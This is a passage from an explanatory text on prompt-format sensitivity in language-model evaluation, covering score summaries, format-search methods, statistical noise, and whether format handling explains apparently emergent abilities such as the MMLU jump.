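A tester who has run several formats must still decide how to summarise them, and the choice depends on who will use the result.

| Summary | What it estimates | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the distance between the best and worst formats | checking whether a result depends on format |
| Mean | accuracy in a format chosen at random from the set | comparing models in general |
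| Worst case | accuracy when the prompt suits the model badly | judging risk to users who do not test their prompts |
| Best format | accuracy after someone has tuned the prompt | choosing a model for one application |
| Whole distribution | the share of formats above or below any score | readers with different needs |

These summaries can rank models differently. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with its best instruction, at 74%, but averaged only 17%. For applications that need both high peaks and consistency, they propose a combined score:

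combined score = best × [1 − (best − mean)]

For Falcon this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. A model that scored 60% under every instruction would get 0.60 and rank well ahead of Falcon.

"Worst case" can mean the accuracy of the single worst format, or the average result when each question gets its own worst phrasing. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, use the second meaning. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every reply with one of its own. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 32% on the original requests, 9% on the worst phrasing of each and 55% on the best.

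The 45-point gap is not comparable with the 2023 study's spread, because it takes the best and worst result for each question, while the spread compares scores for whole formats. In the invented four-question table used earlier to explain the brittleness score, every format scores 50%, so the spread is zero, but taking the worst result for each question gives 25% and taking the best gives 75%. Cao and colleagues' worst-case score is a lower bound for a user who is unlucky every time, and any noise in the judge's verdicts lowers it further. Users would also find it hard to avoid the worst phrasings in advance, because almost none were the worst for all seven models.

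Estimating the whole distribution sounds expensive, since 100 templates on 14,000 questions require 1.4 million answers. Maia Polo and colleagues designed a method called PromptEval that needs only a small fraction of them. It imagines a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question, and samples cells so that all rows and columns get about equal coverage. It then fits a model borrowed from educational testing:

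P(template i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the quality of template i and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. PromptEval fills the empty cells with the predicted probabilities, averages each row to estimate that template's accuracy, and sorts the results. More elaborate versions also predict θᵢ from features of the template, such as whether it contains colons.

On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates using about as many model answers as two ordinary evaluations. Estimating the median takes the fewest answers, and estimating the extremes takes more. The researchers read the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user who knows little about prompting would get. The formula has no term for a template that suits some questions and not others, which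 Sadrieh found to be the main source of variability. It may therefore predict single answers poorly, but this affects the average score for each template less.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

The range depends only on the best and worst formats, so testing every format equally wastes effort on those in the middle. The 2023 study's algorithm, FormatSpread, treats the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must work out which of many slot machines pays best. Each format is a machine, and each correct answer is a win.

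1. The tester samples a set of formats, such as 320, and sets a budget of model answers.
2. Each format gets a starting belief about its accuracy, in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The algorithm sets β to 5 and chooses α so that the mean normally equals the accuracy of the task's original format. If that was 60%, α is 7.5.
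3. In each round, the algorithm draws one random value from every format's curve and picks the format with the highest draw. This rule, Thompson sampling, favours formats that look good but also gives uncertain ones a chance.
4. The chosen format answers 20 new questions. The algorithm adds the number of right answers to α and the number of wrong ones to β. With 14 right, the curve in the example moves from a mean of 60% to one of 66%.
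5. After half the budget, the search turns to the worst format. It keeps everything learned so far and now picks the lowest draw in each round.

With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread on average. Naive sampling, which gives each format 160 questions, came within 4 points. Another bandit method, which picks formats by an optimistic estimate of their accuracy, came only within 11 points. With GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

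### How chance inflates ranges and best scores

A search for extremes also finds lucky and unlucky results. The model imagined earlier, with an independent 50% chance on every question in every format, is in effect tossing a coin. Its true spread is zero, but the spread a tester would expect to see grows with more formats or fewer questions:

| Formats tested | Questions per format | Expected best score | Expected spread |
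|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 52.4% | 4.9 points |
| 320 | 1,000 | 54.6% | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 250 | 54.9% | 9.7 points |
| 320 | 250 | 59.2% | 18.3 points |

The calculation starts from the standard error of one score, which is √(0.25/N) for N questions, or 1.6 points for 1,000 questions and 3.2 for 250. On average, the best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, and the worst is equally far below it. With 320 draws, the distance is about 2.9 standard errors.

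Chance adds less to the spreads of real models than it does to the coin's, but the comparison still calls for caution about GPT-3.5. Its median spread over 320 formats was 6.4 points, less than the coin's expected spread on 1,000 questions. LLaMA-2-70B's median spread was 17.1 points, well above the coin's.

A range of scores across formats means little without the number of formats and questions used, and two ranges are comparable only if those numbers match. The best-scoring format also needs a second test on fresh questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. The format on which the coin scored 59% would fall back to about 50% on new questions.

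Choosing the best format for only one model distorts the comparison, even if the choice holds up on new questions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Contributors to the leaderboard may specify their own prompts. Giving the model bge-large its best prompts while leaving the others on their defaults moved it from fifth place to third. A developer could unintentionally cause the same distortion by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

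### When one format is enough

Sclar and colleagues accept single-format testing for developers who build a system around a model. These developers control the prompt and need only one that works well. The model's accuracy in other formats matters only when they compare the system with a plain model, and they should then choose the plain model's prompt just as carefully.

Testing ten formats takes ten times as many answers as testing one, and the cost is the usual objection to testing more formats. A tester who wants only the mean can avoid most of this cost by drawing a random prompt for each question. Mizrahi and colleagues did this with OpenAI's models, repeating the process 20 times for precision. A single pass costs about as much as an ordinary test and doesn't depend on one prompt, but it can't show how much scores vary across prompts.

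Deciding which formats belong in the set is harder. A mean over 320 machine-generated layouts gives rare and common ones equal weight, and a different set could change which model scores higher. Testing on a single published format at least lets others repeat the test exactly.

### What testers report

Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini omitted the instruction templates used to produce the models' scores. The big public benchmarks published their templates but typically used only one per task.

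Tools for better comparisons are available, including PromptEval, which is part of the public evaluation toolkit PromptBench. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found no benchmark that separated the variance due to prompts from other sources. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish confidence intervals, but these account only for the sampling of test items. Many papers omit even these intervals. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

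### Tests of opinions and alignment

Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to study a model's political leanings or values. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three such tests, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, with three factual ones. They tested models from four families and measured consistency, meaning the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question.

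When only the format changed, consistency was 0.87 on factual questions and 0.74 on opinion questions. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on either, with consistency of about 0.94 and 0.93. Having a right answer can keep a model's choice stable across formats, and opinion questions have none. The measure may exaggerate the difference, since it counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as much as a move from "agree" to "disagree". Even so, a study that infers a model's politics from one format may be reporting an effect of that format.

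There is less evidence on alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery. Many of these tests compare a model's behaviour in two situations, and the two prompts often differ in layout and wording as well as in the feature of interest. A control that changes only the layout would show how much of the difference format alone could produce.

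## What format sensitivity does to claims of emergent abilities

Researchers also compare models of increasing size, and in some of these comparisons abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most later work uses this definition. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted the ability. On a graph, accuracy stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above chance.

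One of Wei and colleagues' curves plots scores on MMLU, where guessing among four options scores 25%, against training compute. Compute is counted in FLOPs, the elementary calculations that training requires. Models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families did no better than guessing up to about 10²² FLOPs, but scored far above chance at 3 to 5 × 10²³. Wei and colleagues call this striking because it could mean that a model must pass that compute threshold to answer knowledge questions across many subjects.

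Sclar and colleagues did not test such curves. They ask only that researchers consider robustness to superficial features before claiming that models have general abilities, such as theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. The challenge to emergence is a further inference. It does not follow from the fact that scores still vary across formats in larger models, because equal variation at every scale would make a curve noisier without creating a jump. A format can create a jump only if it holds small models back more than large ones.

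### How a format can hide knowledge

Testers commonly ask multiple-choice questions in one of two formats. Lettered multiple choice lists the options and asks for a label:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The cloze format leaves the four options out of the prompt. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each full answer ("Venus", "Mercury" and so on) after "Answer:", and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Long answers tend to be less probable, so testers usually correct for length. Both formats remain common, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026).

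Switching to or from a lettered multiple-choice format is a bigger change than replacing a colon with a dash, since only the lettered format lets the model compare the options. It also requires the model to match each option to its letter and answer with the letter alone. A model that can identify Mercury as the planet closest to the Sun might still fail to give the right letter.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and can use the lettered format on a share h of the questions, independently of what it knows. It guesses whenever either is missing. Its expected scores are then

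cloze score = 0.25 + 0.75 × k

lettered score = 0.25 + 0.75 × k × h

Here is an invented family of models in which knowledge rises steadily but format handling arrives late:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Knowledge k | Format handling h | Cloze score | Lettered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.10 | 0.00 | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| 10²¹ | 0.20 | 0.00 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²² | 0.30 | 0.05 | 47.5% | 26.1% |
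| 10²³ | 0.40 | 0.90 | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The cloze score rises by 7.5 points at each step. The lettered score barely moves until 10²² FLOPs and then jumps by 26 points, although knowledge grows no faster there than elsewhere. The sudden change in this example is in format handling. If h had risen as gradually as k, the lettered curve would have bent upwards without a jump.

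Psychologists face the same problem when they test children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can say the words. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call extra requirements such as speech "task demands", and they tested whether these hinder weaker models more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, an easier and a harder version of four kinds of test. In one, the models either chose between sequences of digits or wrote the correct one. In another, the researchers either compared the probabilities the model gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence or asked it which was correct.

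The gap between the two versions generally shrank as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas. The exception was a set of trick problems on which larger models more strongly favored the intuitive wrong answer. The gap also often did not shrink in the Pythia models. In one 7-billion-parameter model, ability showed up earlier in training on the easier versions. Hu and Frank conclude that the scale at which an ability seems to emerge depends partly on the test's other demands.

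### Cloze and lettered scores as models improve

In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores in both cloze and lettered formats during training. Early on, only the cloze score was above chance. The lettered score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens, so a tester using that format alone would have seen no sign of the ability until then. The lettered score eventually overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

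Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, which puts this turning point near 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs. Wei and colleagues' models scored around chance on MMLU up to just below that scale. The agreement is suggestive, but it comes from a single training run.

The same pattern appeared across 15 finished models on ARC-Challenge. The weakest eight scored near chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. The cloze format understated the ability of the strongest model, Llama3-70B, which scored 69.0% in that format and 93.7% with letters. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and reporting the better score.

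Some questions suit one format better, regardless of the model's size. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 newer models without solved examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% in the cloze format. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in the cloze format. Models that handle letters well on one benchmark can therefore look nearly incapable when answering with letters on another. The cloze format also has limits, since an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others.

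Scale alone does not determine when a model learns to answer with letters. On ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues found that StableLM2-1.6B did better with letters, while Falcon-7B, more than four times its size, did better in the cloze format. The original OLMo-7B got its best MMLU score, 40.5%, with cloze questions, while OLMo-7B-0424, a later model of the same size, reached 54.4% with letters. Training data are a likely explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of the training text to resemble question answering, and that those of the later OLMo added instruction data.

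### What happens when every model gets the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the closest available test of whether format handling explains the jump on MMLU. They took 56 base models, which have not been tuned for instructions or chat, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and training compute from roughly 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOPs. They first compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding test-like material to training data. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

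The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, each model went through about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks three times. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on either benchmark.

They also changed the format without any extra training, recasting ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, as lettered questions. The table gives the size of the average difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points. Only the differences in the middle column were large and statistically significant.

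| Benchmark | Cloze | Lettered | Lettered, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The first two columns isolate the effect of format well because they cover the same models and questions. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge came from being better at answering by letter.

For the question of emergence, the researchers kept only the older models and fitted this curve to their MMLU scores:

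accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − cₑ)

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, α is the slope and cₑ marks the point where accuracy starts to rise. They repeated the fit at several stages of practice. They also fitted a straight line to the scores against log compute and recorded R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains.

| Practice questions | Compute at which accuracy starts to rise (FLOPs) | R² of a straight line |
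|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With practice, scores began to rise at the scale of Pythia 410M instead of Pythia 6.9B, which takes about 23 times less training compute. The smallest models still scored no better than guessing, so some of the jump remained, but a steady rise now described the scores well. The cloze format also gave a smoother MMLU curve without any practice. Together, these results are strong evidence against reading the original curve as a threshold for knowledge.

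The practice experiment isolates format less cleanly than the change from cloze to letters does, because models can also learn facts and ways of eliminating wrong answers from a hundred thousand exam questions. Practice on these questions did close the gap on HellaSwag, a different kind of test, which suggests that much of what the models learned applied to lettered questions in general. A cleaner control would use practice questions whose content could not help on MMLU. On GSM8K, practice also moved the starting point to smaller models, but the practice set was about 600,000 mathematics problems, so the models must have learned some mathematics as well as the form of the answers.

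Treating knowledge and format handling as separate quantities, as in the invented table, is also too simple. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, asking for each fact in six ways, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. Once the model knew a fact in one form and could answer a quarter of the facts in another, they expected it to answer that fact in the second form too. In 47.9% of cases, it did not do so on time.

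That criterion is demanding, because a model that has reached only a quarter of the facts in some form has probably not mastered the form. Their second result is harder to attribute to this lack of mastery. In models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they found small sets of components whose removal mainly reduced accuracy on one fact in one form. In a typical example, accuracy on the target fell by between 29% and 89% of its original value, while accuracy on the same fact in other forms fell by at most 8%. A model may therefore have to partly relearn some facts for each way of asking.

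### Two other deflationary arguments

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, locate the jump in the arithmetic of scoring. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A rule that demands the whole answer gives

accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

For an answer of five tokens, a steady rise in p produces a curve that starts almost flat:

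| Accuracy per token p | Accuracy on the whole answer p⁵ | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of token edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models' accuracy was above chance.

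"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures, which check whether the model's answer exactly matches the target or whether it picks the right option. That figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of all BIG-bench results use these measures.

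Changing the metric only rescores a model's outputs, whereas changing the prompt format can change the outputs themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the options are from the truth and so rewards partial progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied it to lettered MMLU questions and still saw a sharp rise in performance. This makes sense if small models cannot connect letters with answers, because their probabilities for "A" to "D" would then reflect little of what they know, whichever metric is used.

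Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that apparently emergent abilities come from the model's capacity to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. This capacity grows predictably with scale, so they do not count it as emergent. They tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had called emergent. In GPT models without instruction tuning, and with no solved examples in the prompt, they found only two emergent abilities. One involved the grammar of nonsense words and the other required recalling facts about Hinduism, so neither called for reasoning.

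Solved examples also show a model what form the answer should take, so removing them makes the format harder to handle. To guard against this, Lu and colleagues rewrote the prompts for untuned models, searched for the best variant, tried having models answer by letter, and read 50 outputs per task. Choosing the best prompt inflates scores, so the remaining failures are more convincing. But a model that fails without examples may lack the skill or not recognise the task, and their design cannot fully separate the two. The largest GPT model in this comparison was the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is a poor guide to current systems.

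### How defenders of emergence reply

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about metrics in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. They accepted that accuracy can hide progress, but noted that this did not explain or predict where accuracy would start to rise. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where models don't produce long answers that could be partly right. Format handling could plausibly explain some of these jumps, including the one on MMLU.

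"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed and may fall with better training data. Finding an ability in smaller models than first reported is therefore compatible with the paper's definition of emergence. But it weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the ability, because testers could have done so by giving smaller models a cloze test or some practice.

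Another reply is that even if the argument from format is correct, handling a format is itself an ability. OLMo-7B-0424 could not use lettered options early in training but later could, which matters to anyone who needs the model to choose from a list. On this view, the curve reflects a real change in the model, but it is a mistake to describe that change as gaining knowledge.

Later defenders of emergence look for evidence beyond benchmark curves. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs then rises smoothly even though individual runs jump. They also adopt a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who ask for a simple internal mechanism that explains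 the new behaviour. By that standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Evidence of this kind exists for a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested. Format sensitivity does not count against a mechanism found inside a model, but researchers would still need to show that the mechanism performs the skill and not merely the answering procedure.

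### Why failure and success are different kinds of evidence

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed. In the invented family, the model trained with 10²² FLOPs has learned 30% of the answers but scores 26.1% with letters, while a model that has learned none scores 25%. The standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so the lettered test cannot distinguish the two models. The cloze test can, because they score 47.5% and 25% on it.

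This matters most when a tester wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A low score from one untuned prompt is weak evidence of that, and failure in several formats, even after training on similar tasks, is much stronger. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on tuned models may be preferable where safety is at stake, although tuning needs suitable data and more computation.

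A score well above chance shows that a model can do a task in the format tested, but it may still fail in other formats. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial chatbots on the same news questions with and without five answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them, though the ranking of the chatbots did not change. Random guessing on the questions they could not answer unaided would explain about 6 points of that gap. The remaining 10 or so probably came from recognising the right answer or ruling out wrong ones.

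Lee and colleagues note a more serious problem. Models can sometimes score well on multiple-choice tests even when the tester removes the question, because the options contain clues. Claims about theory of mind face both problems. If a model answers a story about a mistaken belief correctly in one layout and wrongly in another, the results prove neither that it cannot track beliefs nor that it does so reliably. Testers need to vary the layout to measure reliability and vary the story to rule out shortcuts.

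Some achievements can be checked directly rather than inferred from a test score. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a computer verifies every step, the proof is correct whatever prompt led to it. However, only repeated trials could show how often the model would succeed with other prompts.
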